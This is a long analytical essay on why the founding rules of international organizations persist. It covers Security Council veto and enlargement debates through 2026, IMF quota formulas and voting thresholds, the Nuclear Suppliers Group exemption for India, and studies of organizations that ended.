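The United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, updated August 2026) lists 20 vetoes under the rule. Fourteen led to debates, none of which produced a resolution, and emergency sessions dealt with the other six. The rule does not seem to have discouraged vetoes. Permanent members blocked seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986, though they might have blocked even more without the rule.

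The Assembly debated two more vetoes in autumn 2026. In September China and Russia vetoed a US draft on monitoring sanctions against Iran, which had won eleven votes (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). The Assembly discussed that veto on 1 October, according to *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues 2026). On 30 October Russia vetoed a US draft on Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco annexed in 1975. The Assembly debated this veto on 10 November, according to *La Asamblea General de la ONU debate el veto ruso* (Observer 2026), a post on a campaign site. By then the UN's 35-year-old peacekeeping mission in the territory had lost its mandate.

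The Russian veto was only part of the reason the mission ended. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, reported that the US draft would itself have closed the mission in April 2027. Russia then proposed a simple one-year extension, which needed nine votes and won three, with one against and eleven abstentions, so the United States did not need its veto. Gaston's *Beyond the Veto* attributes the end of the mission to the Russian veto and looks to earlier precedents for ways the Assembly could respond, but a debate about the veto could not have supplied the votes the extension lacked.

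### Raising money without moving votes

When the IMF raises money through a general increase in quotas, it reopens the question of how votes are divided. Borrowing avoids this because the lenders' quotas stay the same. The IMF signs credit agreements with governments or central banks, draws on them when it needs money, and repays the lenders later.

In 1962 ten industrial countries agreed to lend the IMF up to about 6 billion dollars under the General Arrangements to Borrow. Switzerland joined the lending in 1964, although it did not become an IMF member until 1992. A larger set of credit lines, the New Arrangements to Borrow, followed in 1998, and after the financial crisis of 2008 participants expanded it to about 370 billion special drawing rights, more than all quotas combined at the time. In 2009 China also agreed to buy up to 50 billion dollars of IMF notes, but the purchase did not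 increase its share of the votes, which was less than 4 percent.

Lenders do have some control over the money. The IMF can activate the New Arrangements only if participants with 85 percent of the credit lines agree. The United States provided almost 19 percent of the expanded total, so it could block activation on its own, as it can block amendments. Borrowing is also less secure than quotas because the agreements expire and lenders may decline to renew them.

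Other states have gone further and created their own bank. China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013, and it opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members and planned capital of 100 billion dollars. Britain, France, Germany and Italy joined despite American objections, while the United States and Japan stayed out. China holds roughly a quarter of the votes, far more than it has in the IMF or the World Bank.

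The new bank's founding rules resemble the ones its supporters had complained about. Its most important decisions require three-quarters of the votes, so China can block them alone. Each founding member also has 600 extra votes that later members cannot get. The bank neither replaced the older institutions nor changed their voting rules. It finances infrastructure, so it cannot do the IMF's job of rescuing countries that run short of foreign currency. China remained a member of the IMF and the World Bank, and the new bank made many of its early loans jointly with the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank.

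### An exception for India and a treaty without the nuclear powers

Although the NPT's 1967 cutoff excludes India from nuclear-weapon status, India obtained one of the main benefits of that status through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of governments that export nuclear technology. They formed the group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. From 1992 their guidelines allowed exports to a country outside the five nuclear-weapon states only if it accepted international inspection of all its nuclear facilities. India refused because it wanted to keep its weapons programme.

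The United States agreed in 2005 to seek an exception for India. India promised to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. On 6 September 2008 the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed by consensus to exempt India from the rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. India could then import reactors and uranium for civilian use while its military facilities stayed closed to inspectors.

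None of this required the consent of the NPT's parties as a whole, most of which do not belong to the group. The treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state did not change, and the exemption applied only to India, which left Pakistan and Israel under the old guidelines. Every member of the group had to agree to the exemption, so the informal route was also subject to a veto. The same rule stopped India from joining the group after it applied in 2016, because China and some other members objected that it had not joined the NPT.

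The states behind the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons pursued the opposite aim. They avoided the nuclear-weapon states' veto over NPT amendments by writing a separate treaty, which a conference of willing states could adopt by vote. In July 2017, 122 states voted for it, the Netherlands voted against, and Singapore abstained. It entered into force in January 2021. The treaty bans every party from possessing nuclear weapons, so it has no privileged class of members.

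But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has yet joined the ban. Nearly all of its parties had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. Supporters hope that the ban will make the weapons less acceptable over time.

### Organizations that ended

States can also let an organization end, and its founding rules then end too. In *What kills international organisations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) traced 561 intergovernmental organizations created between 1815 and 2006, each with a charter, a permanent administration and at least three member states. By 2016, 216 (about two-fifths) had ended. Their treaties had expired, their members had dissolved them, other organizations had replaced or absorbed them, or they had fallen into disuse.

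International organizations ended most often when world politics was unstable. Between 1914 and 1923, they ended at a rate of 35 percent per decade, and between 1939 and 1949 at 27 percent. In the calmer years from 1968 to 1978, the rate was 8 percent. Young organizations were especially vulnerable, and 55 percent of those less than ten years old ended in the period around the Second World War. Security organizations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, such as bodies that set standards.

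The organizations that ended between 1968 and 1978 were also smaller, averaging eight members compared with 28 for the survivors. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that size may not directly affect survival, because an organization that works well may both attract members and last longer.

*The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre 2022) found a lower overall death rate of 26 percent among 534 organizations, partly because it usually did not count a replacement or merger as a death. The paper classed an organization as major if it had at least half of all states as members, strong powers such as a court, or at least 50 staff.

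| Type of organization | Number | Ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 534 | 140 | 26% |
| Minor | 381 | 124 | 33% |
| Major by at least one measure | 153 | 16 | 10% |
| At least half of all states as members | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| Strong powers | 45 | 6 | 13% |
| At least 50 staff | 126 | 6 | 5% |
| Major by all three measures | 11 | 0 | 0% |

After checking individual cases, Dijkstra and Debre raised the count of dead major organizations from 16 to 21. Some of the 21 are doubtful, such as a commission on pollution in the Moselle river that still has a working secretariat. They conclude that the true number is between one and two dozen, which still makes the death of a major organization unusual.

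The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, is the most famous addition to the list. The United States had never joined it, and the Soviet Union was hostile because the League had expelled it in 1939. The victors of the Second World War therefore accepted the effort of negotiating a new organization. The UN took over the League's buildings in Geneva and employed about 200 of its officials, but dropped the rule that let any member of the League's Council block a decision. For a study of founding rules, an organization being replaced therefore matters as much as one ending outright, since the work may continue under new rules.

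An organization can sometimes survive formal opposition from a great power. The Bank for International Settlements opened in 1930 to handle German war reparations, which ended two years later. In 1944 the conference that created the IMF called for the bank's liquidation, with strong American support. The bank survived because it could pay for itself and because European central bankers valued it as a place to cooperate. By then it had also taken on other work, quite different from its original task, though it looked unchanged from outside.

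### What survivors hide

Most research on why organizations last has examined organizations that survived. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni points out that many scholars asked why NATO outlived the Cold War, but few compared it with the alliances that dissolved once their enemies had gone. This survivor bias makes institutions look more durable than they are.

Studying only the organizations that survived could overstate how often founding rules last. Suppose that all 345 surviving organizations in her data had kept their original voting rules. A study of survivors would find that founding rules last 100 percent of the time, but only 61 percent of the 561 organizations that states created would still have those rules in force. Members might have abandoned the others because they could not change the rules.

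Survivorship bias also makes it hard to say why rules last. Even if every long-lived organization gave its strongest members a veto, the veto would be a much weaker explanation for their survival if the organizations that collapsed had one too. The UN Charter, the IMF Articles, the NPT and the IAEA Statute have all survived, so comparing only these four cannot establish why rules last.

The objection is weaker for large organizations, because few of them have died. The data also record only whether an organization exists, not whether its rules have changed or still matter. An organization may count as alive for decades after its members have moved their important business elsewhere.

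Eilstrup-Sangiovanni takes the lower death rate of older organizations as a sign of path dependence, but the same pattern would appear if some organizations were fragile from the start and died early. Her finding that deaths cluster around wars and economic crises fits the continuing-power explanation, though it does not show whether the newly powerful states caused the deaths.

### Whether workarounds protect the privilege

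Defenders of the inherited-privilege explanation can accept all these examples but conclude that informal change helps a privilege survive, because a workaround deals with the most urgent problem and leaves members with less reason to change the rule that caused it. For example, the IMF's ability to borrow reduces the pressure to redistribute quotas. Similarly, when the General Assembly debates a veto, it may seem to have done something about it.

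Some reformers at the UN have shared this worry. In 2012 Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland proposed that the Security Council's permanent members explain their vetoes and refrain from using them to block action against genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The permanent members opposed the proposal, and the UN's top lawyer advised that it would need a two-thirds majority. According to Security Council Report, other states also objected because they feared that focusing on the Council's working methods would distract from changing its structure. The five countries withdrew the proposal.

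Holders of a privilege also tend to support the workarounds that restrict them least. France, the United Kingdom and the United States co-sponsored the 2022 rule on debating vetoes. Security Council Report suggests several reasons for their support: the rule drew attention to Russia's veto over Ukraine, France and Britain had not cast a veto since 1989, and the Assembly already discussed most American vetoes because they concerned Israel and the Palestinians. Voluntary pledges of restraint have followed the same pattern. By March 2026, 130 member states had backed a code of conduct on mass atrocities, but France and Britain were the only permanent members among them.

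It is harder to show that workarounds reduce the demand for reform. After receiving its exemption, India kept seeking membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and a permanent seat on the Security Council. China kept asking for a larger IMF quota after it lent the Fund money and founded its own bank. A rival body may even strengthen a reformer's position by making a threat to leave more credible. Hanrieder adds that new layers can eventually replace the original institution or make it irrelevant, in which case the privilege survives but is worth less.

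A privilege loses more of its value when others can provide what it controls. Many governments can lend money or sell uranium, so states found ways around the IMF's quotas and the suppliers' guidelines. But only the Security Council can make decisions that bind every member of the UN, and a state that wants a permanent seat on it still needs an amendment to the Charter.

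## The Security Council veto: does the amendment rule block reform, or disagreement over what should replace it?

Only one enlargement of the Security Council has reached the ratification stage, in 1963, and all five permanent members ratified it. Every later proposal stalled in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Either the other members cannot agree on who should get new seats and with what rights, or they expect a permanent member to refuse ratification and so change or drop their proposals.

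### The bargain of 1945

American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted an outline of the Charter at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in 1944, but they could not agree on how the Council would vote. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over every important decision, including decisions on disputes involving the veto holder. The United States and Britain thought a party to a dispute should not vote on it. At Yalta in February 1945, Stalin accepted Roosevelt's compromise. A permanent member could veto enforcement action, even against itself, but could not veto procedural decisions and had to abstain when the Council tried to peacefully settle a dispute involving that member. The Americans wanted the veto as much as the Soviets did. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, had told senators in 1944 that the United States would not stay in the organization a day without a veto.

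Fifty states met in San Francisco from April to June 1945 to settle the text of the UN Charter. The Australian foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, led the opposition to the Yalta formula. Most smaller states accepted that the great powers would supply the troops and therefore needed a veto over using them, but they objected to letting one state stop the Council from investigating a dispute or recommending a settlement. The great powers replied on 7 June that even an investigation could start a chain of events that ended in enforcement, and that they could not be expected to act on a decision they had opposed. They added that the elected members would also have a collective veto, because the five permanent members needed two more votes to reach the required seven.

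An Australian amendment to exempt peaceful settlement from the veto lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The Yalta formula then passed by 30 votes to 2, again with 15 abstentions. During the debate Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show what defeating the veto would do to it. Colombia and Ecuador still cited their 1945 refusal to support the veto at a meeting in April 2026, according to an automatically generated transcript in UN Transcripts' *General Assembly*.

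The smaller states accepted the veto because the great powers would otherwise have stayed out, but they won concessions elsewhere. The Assembly gained the right to discuss anything within the scope of the Charter, and Latin American states secured a right of collective self-defence that protected their regional alliance. The conference also adopted a statement that a member might withdraw in exceptional circumstances, such as when an amendment won the necessary majority but failed to obtain the ratifications it needed. The founders had therefore foreseen that a permanent member might block a popular amendment, and they chose to let the disappointed majority leave the organization but not override the veto.

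Several delegations had wanted a conference to review the Charter within a fixed number of years, with no veto over its results. Article 109(3) provided only that, if no review conference had met by the Assembly's tenth annual session, the agenda of that session would include a proposal to call one. Approval would take any seven members of the Council and a simple majority of the Assembly, instead of the usual two-thirds. The conference's amendments would still need the usual ratifications.

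At its tenth session, in November 1955, the Assembly decided that a review conference should take place "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee of all members to suggest a date. The Security Council agreed in December by nine votes to one, with France abstaining. The Soviet Union voted against but could not veto the decision. However, the Assembly had also said that a review needed "auspicious international circumstances", which did not exist during the Cold War. The committee repeatedly recommended waiting, and the conference has never taken place.

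Members had technically kept their promise, since they had only promised to consider a conference. The episode is some evidence that the amendment rule matters, because making it easier to start a review achieved little while any permanent member could reject the outcome.

### The enlargement of 1963–65

By December 1963, decolonization had helped raise UN membership from 51 to 113, but the Council still had six elected members. African and Asian states wanted more seats, and Latin American states wanted to keep their share. On 17 December, the Assembly voted 97 to 11, with 4 abstentions, to add four elected seats. Only one permanent member voted for the amendment, yet all five had ratified it within 21 months.

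| Permanent member | Assembly vote in 1963 | Ratification in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| China (government on Taiwan) | For | 2 August |
| France | Against | 24 August |
| Soviet Union | Against | 10 February |
| United Kingdom | Abstained | 4 June |
| United States | Abstained | 31 August |

The Soviet Union had long argued that members could not amend the Charter while the government on Taiwan held China's seat, because an amendment needed China's ratification. Beijing weakened this argument by accusing the Soviet Union of using China as a pretext for denying seats to Africa and Asia. The two communist governments were competing for influence there, which probably helps explain why the Soviet Union was the first permanent member to ratify. The United States and Britain had preferred a smaller increase. But once the Soviet Union had ratified, a Western refusal would have frustrated more than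 ninety states and given the Soviet Union a diplomatic victory.

The permanent members could also accept the amendment because it left the veto untouched. The Western powers did lose some influence. In a Council of eleven, the United States could usually find a seven-vote majority among friendly governments, and it did not cast its first veto until 1970. A majority was harder to assemble once the Council had fifteen members.

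It is still disputed whether the enlargement weakened the permanent members as a group. India's ambassador argued in April 2026 that it strengthened them, because the Council went from five veto holders and six elected members to five and ten. This is true of the veto, which a smaller share of the Council now holds. But the change in numbers weakened the permanent members on other votes. If united, they used to need two elected members to pass a resolution and now need four. The ten elected members can also pass a resolution alone if the permanent members abstain, which was impossible with only six. This happened in December 1973 with a resolution on a Middle East peace conference.

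Two permanent members voted against the enlargement in the Assembly but later ratified it, so reformers cannot assume that a permanent member that votes against an amendment will refuse to ratify it. But the enlargement is not evidence that the five would ratify a change to the veto or share permanent status with other states.

The two later amendments also left the permanent members' special rights intact. One, in force since 1968, only adjusted Article 109 to the larger Security Council. The other, in 1973, doubled the Economic and Social Council, another UN body, from 27 to 54 members, after the 1965 amendments had already enlarged it from 18. Nobody knows how the amendment rule would work on a change that reduced the permanent members' rights, because the Assembly has never adopted one.

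### Proposals that stalled in the Assembly

After the Cold War, Japan and Germany, which paid a large share of the UN budget, sought permanent seats, as did several developing countries. In December 1993 the Assembly created a working group on the Council's size. Its chairman, the Malaysian diplomat Razali Ismail, presented a plan in March 1997 for a Council of 24. The plan would add four elected seats and five permanent seats without a veto. Two of the new permanent seats would go to industrialized countries and one each to Africa, Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean.

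Razali wanted the Assembly to approve the outline first, choose the new permanent members next and adopt the Charter amendment last. This would have let supporters build momentum before they had to meet the Charter's amendment threshold. Italy, Pakistan, Mexico and other members of an informal group called the Coffee Club resisted, partly because their regional rivals were likely to get the permanent seats. The United States would not accept a Council of more than 20 or 21 members. The plan never came to a vote.

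In November 1998 the Assembly resolved to take no decision on enlarging the Council without the votes of two-thirds of all UN members. This closed Razali's route by extending the Charter's high threshold to the preliminary steps. The Charter did not require this, and no permanent member could have imposed it alone, so the resolution is good evidence that other states were also obstructing reform. Uniting for Consensus, the successor to the Coffee Club, still relies on it. In June 2026 Italy, speaking for the group, called the resolution one of only two legal sources of the negotiators' mandate (UN Transcripts, *General Assembly*, 2026).

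In 2005 three groups submitted rival drafts before a UN summit. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the G4, proposed six new permanent members, which would not use a veto before a review fifteen years later. The African Union also wanted six but insisted that they have a veto from the start. Uniting for Consensus proposed ten more elected seats and no new permanent ones. The G4 needed African votes to reach a two-thirds majority and tried to agree on a joint text, but an African Union summit in August upheld the demand for a veto.

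Two permanent members had meanwhile openly opposed the G4 draft. In July an American representative urged the Assembly to vote against it, and in August China's ambassador said that his country and the United States would work to stop it. The sponsors never put any of the three drafts to a vote. The G4 lacked the votes, which suggests disagreement among the wider membership. But some governments may have withheld support because they saw little reason to offend Washington or Beijing over an amendment that was unlikely to enter into force.

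*Why is change so slow?* (Hosli and Dörfler, 2017) cites private diplomatic cables from 2007 in which the US mission to the UN warned that enlargement would "dilute U.S. influence". The mission counted on six votes at the start of most discussions, including those of Britain, France and three other European members, and so needed only three more. It expected Brazil, India and most African states to be less sympathetic than its European allies. The United States, Britain and France had publicly expressed some support for enlargement, but the cables show that they were ready to stop any plan that encroached on the "special status" of permanent members. Public statements of support are therefore weak evidence that a permanent member would ratify an amendment.

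The current intergovernmental negotiations began in 2009. The Assembly's mandate calls for a solution with the "widest possible political acceptance" and covers five subjects: categories of membership, the veto, regional representation, the Council's size and working methods, and its relationship with the Assembly. Under the principle that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, a group that objects on one subject can hold up the other four.

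The parties also disagree about whether to negotiate from a written text. The 2025 summary of the talks, the IGN Co-Chairs' *Revised Co-Chairs' Elements Paper on Convergences and Divergences*, lists the G4, the Nordic and Benelux countries and the L.69 group of developing countries in favour. Uniting for Consensus, the African Group and the Arab Group wanted agreement on principles first. World leaders had tried to speed up the talks in September 2024 by encouraging negotiators, in the Pact for the Future, to combine the proposals into a "consolidated model". The negotiators had not produced one by the end of the 2026 session.

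### The 2026 session

Governments' proposals in 2026 were close to those of 2005. At the opening meeting in January, as UN Transcripts shows, the G4 again proposed six new permanent members and Uniting for Consensus again proposed none. The L.69 group also wanted six. In March, AlBanai (2026), Kuwait's ambassador and a co-chair of the talks, described the division over new permanent seats as "deeply entrenched" in *Recent developments and current state of the Inter-Governmental Negotiation (IGN)*. AlBanai suggested "fixed regional seats" as a compromise. The Assembly would elect countries to these seats for longer terms, with up to two re-elections, and they would have a veto while they served.

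| Proposal | Council size | New permanent seats | Other new seats | Veto for new members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razali, 1997 | 24 | 5 | 4 | No |
| G4, 2005 | 25 | 6 | 4 | Not before a review after 15 years |
| African Union, 2005 | 26 | 6 | 5 | Yes, for permanent members |
| Uniting for Consensus, 2005 | 25 | 0 | 10 | No |
| G4, 2026 | 25 or 26 | 6 | 4 or 5 | Not before a review after 15 years |
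| L.69, 2026 | 27 | 6 | 6 | Yes, for permanent members |
| Uniting for Consensus, 2026 | Up to 27 | 0 | Up to 12 | No |
| Fixed regional seats, 2026 | Up to about 22 | 0 | 6 or 7 | Yes, for the regional seats |

At the April meeting on the veto, the G4 maintained that new permanent members should in principle have the same responsibilities and obligations as the existing ones. To make negotiation easier, it offered that they would not use the veto until members had decided the matter at a review 15 years after the reform took effect. This would postpone the dispute, but much depends on how the review would decide. If extending the veto required another Charter amendment, any of the present five could refuse, and the new members might wait indefinitely. The Charter review conference is a discouraging precedent, since the Assembly decided in 1955 to hold it and it has never taken place.

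The African Group rejected transitional arrangements of this kind. Its speaker, from Sierra Leone, said they would create seats "permanent in name but unequal in practice". L.69 said it too would refuse permanent seats with lesser rights. India belongs to L.69 and the G4, and supports both the offer to wait and the principle of equal rights. In October it stressed equal rights, and The New Indian Express' *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be ‘second-class’* (2026) reported its demand that all permanent members have a veto for as long as the veto exists.

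Pakistan opposed both new permanent seats and new vetoes. It argued that the veto causes the Council's paralysis and that giving it to more states would make this worse. "The problem cannot be the solution," its ambassador said, according to Dawn's *‘Privilege for none’* (2026). Pakistan preferred to add elected members. If a Council of 26 required roughly the same share of votes as now, a resolution would need 16, so the permanent five would have to persuade eleven other members instead of four. A permanent member that used its veto would also be overriding a larger majority, which would be harder to justify. The argument has force, though a permanent member could still block any resolution it disliked. Pakistan also has a national interest in opposing new permanent seats, because its rival India would be a leading candidate for one.

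The co-chairs circulated a revised elements paper on 10 June, and delegations responded five days later. India objected that the paper did not define "convergence", which it thought should mean a majority position rather than unanimity. The paper attributed support for expanding both categories to "a significant number of delegations", but India believed most members supported it. India also rejected the fixed regional seats, saying the idea had not come from a member state, would not expand the permanent category and would in effect give elected members a veto. Jayaraman (2026), in *India Criticizes UN Security Council Reform Paper, Calls for Text-Based Negotiations*, adds that India wanted a negotiating text with milestones and timelines.

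The G4 counted more than 110 states that had expressed support for expanding both categories during the session, and compared this with the 97 needed for a majority. But a Charter amendment and any preliminary decision under the 1998 resolution each need 129 votes. The supporters also disagree about whether new permanent members should have a veto, so a specific proposal might win less support than the general idea. Pakistan and other members of Uniting for Consensus disputed the claim of broad support, pointing out that many governments had not spoken and that some belonged to several groups.

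The permanent members also disagreed among themselves. France supported permanent seats for all four G4 countries and two for Africa, and Britain also favoured adding both permanent and elected seats. In 2024 the United States had backed two permanent seats for Africa, without a veto. China said there was consensus only on adding elected seats. Both China and Russia opposed adding developed countries, which would count against Germany and Japan, and China rejected any fixed timetable.

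On 28 July the Assembly carried the negotiations over to its next session. China welcomed the decision and called the talks "the only legitimate platform" for reform (Xinhua, *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform*, 2026). India complained that 17 rounds had produced nothing concrete (Pandey, *UNSC Reform Cannot Remain Hostage To Interests Of A Select Few Nations*, 2026).

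### Weighing the two answers

The answer depends on the reform. Most states that speak about the veto would like to abolish it, and several explain why they do not press for this. L.69 called abolition "the right answer" but said it was not achievable for now because amendments require the permanent members' concurrence. Italy, speaking for Uniting for Consensus, and Türkiye, speaking for itself, gave the same reason. Their agreement is more convincing because these governments support opposing plans for new seats. The amendment rule discourages states from pressing for abolition, so no permanent member has to refuse it.

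Disagreement over what to add explains more of the failure to add seats than the amendment rule does. A plan to add only elected members would resemble the amendment that all five permanent members ratified in 1965, and China already describes the idea as a matter of consensus. The plan lacks the votes because the G4, L.69 and the African Group all insist on new permanent seats. Even if two-thirds of members could amend the Charter without the permanent five, the plan would fall short unless some of these states changed their minds.

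However, the veto itself is one source of that disagreement among reformers, even when its holders say nothing. India told the June meeting that adding only elected members would be "bordering on failure" because it would not change the permanent members' power over decisions. African states demand a veto because others have one. Uniting for Consensus would have less reason to resist new permanent members if permanent seats carried no special rights.

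Reformers also face a dilemma over the veto. Giving it to new permanent members would dilute the privilege of the present five and alarm states that fear more deadlock, but withholding it may lose many of Africa's 54 votes. The G4 tries to satisfy both sides by proposing a fifteen-year delay on the new members' veto. It may be anticipating a refusal by the permanent members, but the delay also addresses the fears of states such as the Nordic countries, which want fewer vetoes. The African Union's demand for an immediate veto suggests that not every group shapes its proposals around what the permanent members will accept.

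Hosli and Dörfler put more weight on the amendment rule, especially the two-thirds threshold. They calculate the chance that the Assembly would reach two-thirds if each member voted yes or no independently with equal probability. It is 1.2 percent with 51 members, 0.032 percent with 101, and about 0.0002 percent, or one in 600,000, with 193. (Their paper prints the last figure as 0.000002 percent, but 0.000002 is the probability as a fraction, not a percentage.) A simple majority would have about a 50 percent chance at any size.

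The calculation shows how a fixed threshold can become harder to meet as membership grows, but it is a poor guide to real votes because governments negotiate and vote in groups. The same assumptions give the 1963 amendment a less than 0.02 percent chance of passing, yet it won 97 votes out of 113. Hosli and Dörfler acknowledge that they underestimate the chances of agreement. They also argue that regional groups can block reform, but by their figures the African and Asian groups each have about 28 percent of the members and would need allies to exceed one-third and block an amendment.

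The case offers some support for the inherited-privilege explanation over the continuing-power one. Britain and France have kept their seats and vetoes although India, Japan and Germany now have comparable or larger economies. Those three have campaigned for decades without winning permanent seats, and none has left the UN. But Britain and France have not faced a reform of their position with enough votes to pass, so it is unclear whether their formal rights alone would protect them.

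The amendment rule would clearly be the obstacle if a proposal won 129 votes in the Assembly and a permanent member then refused to ratify it. If all five permanent members publicly committed to a plan and it still failed to win 129 votes, the obstacle would be disagreement. In the meantime, diplomatic records could help, particularly if they showed that sponsors weakened or withdrew drafts after private warnings from a permanent member, or that governments withheld votes because they thought ratification was hopeless.

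In June, Romania suggested a sequence that would come close to such a test. Members would first add elected seats for the under-represented regions, then hold a wider review conference a few years later. The first step would show whether the permanent members would again accept an enlargement that left their veto unchanged. But India and the African Group would have to vote for that step without assurance that the second would follow.

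## IMF voting shares: does a scheduled review keep votes in line with economic weight?

The UN Charter fixes the number of Security Council seats, so members must amend it to add one. IMF votes are easier to change because they depend mainly on quotas, which members can adjust without an amendment. The IMF's Articles of Agreement also require a general review of quotas at least every five years, but these reviews do not ensure that votes follow economic weight. Of the sixteen numbered reviews completed, seven produced no increase in quotas, and the latest proposed the same percentage increase for every member, which would leave their shares unchanged.

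### A formula built to fit the answer

In April 1943 Harry Dexter White, who led American planning for the Fund at the US Treasury, asked Raymond Mikesell, an economist on his staff, for a formula to set the quotas. Mikesell described the task in a memoir, *The Bretton Woods Debates* (1994). White wanted the formula to use national income, foreign trade, and holdings of gold and dollars. He left the weights to Mikesell but told him what results to aim for: about 2.9 billion dollars for the United States, half as much for Britain and its colonies, slightly less for the Soviet Union, and less again for China. Roosevelt had already approved this ranking of the main wartime allies, and White did not mind where France ranked.

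Mikesell tried dozens of combinations of weights and trade figures, and admitted that he took some freedom with the estimates of national income. He arrived at this:

Quota = (0.02Y + 0.05R + 0.10M + 0.10V) × (1 + X/Y)

Y is national income, R is gold and dollar holdings, M is average imports, V is the largest variation in exports and X is average exports. The last bracket raises the quota of countries that export much of what they produce.

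The American delegation did not show the formula to the Bretton Woods conference in July 1944. Mikesell gave the quota committee a rambling talk on the factors behind the figures and tried to make the process sound scientific, though he thought the delegates could tell it wasn't. The delegates then bargained over the figures. The Soviet Union got a quota of $1,200 million, far more than the formula had produced, but never joined. China and France complained about their quotas. Because the original shares were bargained over, they were never a neutral measure of economic weight from which later shares could drift.

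### Basic votes

The founders also gave each member 250 basic votes, to give small countries some say and to recognize the equality of states. Basic votes made up 11.3 percent of the total for the original list of members, and their share rose above 15 percent in 1958 as more countries joined. It then fell to about 2 percent by 2008, because quotas grew many times over while each member still had 250 basic votes.

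The amendment that took effect in 2011 nearly tripled basic votes, which each member receives in equal number, and set them at 5.502 percent of all votes, so quota increases no longer dilute them. This restored about half of their original weight. Ethiopia's quota of 300.7 million special drawing rights (SDR) is 0.06 percent of all quotas, but its 4,459 votes are 0.09 percent of the total (Yaregal 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*). Its quota accounts for 3,007 of those votes, and the other 1,452 are basic votes. The United States also has 1,452 basic votes, but they make almost no difference to its total of about 831,000.

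### The present formula and the gap

For decades the IMF worked with several quota formulas at once. In 2008 members agreed on a single one:

Calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the member's share of the world total. GDP is a weighted average of output at market exchange rates (60 percent) and output adjusted for price differences (40 percent). Openness is the sum of a country's current payments and receipts, such as those for trade and investment income. Variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, as a rough guide to how likely it is to need a loan.

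The exponent, 0.95, is a compression factor that moves some of the total from large members to small ones. If the expression in brackets is 16 percent for one country and 0.1 percent for another, the first is 160 times the second before compression and about 124 times the second after it. The IMF then rescales all the results to add up to 100 percent.

The formula gave China about 14 percent of quotas on the data available at the time of the 16th review. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) lists China's actual share as 6.40 percent, slightly less than Japan's 6.47 percent, although China's economy is several times larger. The United States has a quota of SDR 82,994.2 million, according to the IMF, which is 17.4 percent of the total and more than the formula would give it.

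| Member | Calculated quota share | Actual quota share | Gap | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 15% | 17.4% | About 2.5 points too high | 16.5% |
| China | About 14% | 6.4% | About 7.5 points too low | 6.1% |

The formula is a compromise, and a different one would produce different gaps. If quotas followed GDP at market exchange rates alone, China would have about 17 percent and the United States about 26 percent, so both would be under-represented. The formula's openness measure favors European countries, because trade among members of the European Union counts as foreign trade. Whether a country has too few votes therefore depends partly on the weights, which governments choose with the results in mind, as White did in 1943.

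### Why regular reviews have not closed the gap

The Board of Governors, on which every member has a governor, must hold the review, but it proposes an adjustment only if it thinks one is appropriate.

No member's quota can change without its consent, so an over-represented country can refuse a cut. In practice, a review changes shares only by raising total quotas and giving some members more than a proportional part of the increase. Shares therefore change slowly even when every member cooperates. Suppose total quotas grow by a fraction g, and members distribute a fraction s of the increase by the quota formula and the rest in proportion to existing quotas. The gap between each member's actual share and its share under the formula then shrinks by a fraction gs/(1 + g). A 50 percent increase distributed entirely by formula would close a third of each gap and raise China's share from 6.4 percent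 to about 8.9 percent. An increase distributed entirely in proportion to existing quotas closes no gap, and historically members have distributed roughly 70 percent of quota increases that way.

Any change in quotas also needs 85 percent of the votes, so any member or group with more than 15 percent can block it. The United States can do so alone. Germany, France, Britain and the Netherlands together have about 15.1 percent, as do Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. A realignment therefore needs the support of the United States and at least some of the countries on each side of the dispute.

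The United States also has a reason to be wary of the present formula. A member needs more than 15 percent of the votes to block a decision alone, which requires about 15.8 percent of quotas because basic votes take up part of the total. If the United States had its calculated quota share of about 15 percent, it would have only about 14.2 percent of the votes and would lose this power. American governments can avoid this by insisting on gradual change, or by seeking a new formula that gives more weight to GDP.

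### How 80 percent became 85

Members raised the original 80 percent requirement in two steps, for different reasons. The amendment that created special drawing rights, which took effect in 1969, applied the 85 percent requirement to quota changes arising from a general review. France and its partners in the European Economic Community had pressed for the higher figure. Together the six had about 16 percent of the votes, enough to block such changes under the new rule but not the old one. The United States had about 22 percent and could block them under either rule.

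The 1978 amendment raised the threshold for amending the Articles to 85 percent as well. By then the American share was falling toward 20 percent, and quota increases that took effect that year lowered it slightly. American negotiators had sought the higher threshold so that the United States could accept a smaller share without losing its veto.

The 1978 change closely matches Hanrieder's theory, in which reformers obtain a concession by giving the holder of a privilege something in return. The United States gave up votes but kept its right to block decisions, which mattered most to it. The 1969 change fits less well, because the countries that benefited were gaining a blocking right rather than defending one. Each government seems to have wanted the required majority to be just high enough for its own group to block decisions, and nobody has since gathered the 85 percent of votes needed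 to lower it.

### The 2010 reform and the US Congress

The largest recent realignment came from the 14th review, which the governors approved in December 2010. It doubled total quotas and moved about six percentage points of quota share to emerging economies and other under-represented members. China's share rose from 4.0 to 6.4 percent, which took it from sixth place to third. The American share fell only from 17.7 to 17.4 percent.

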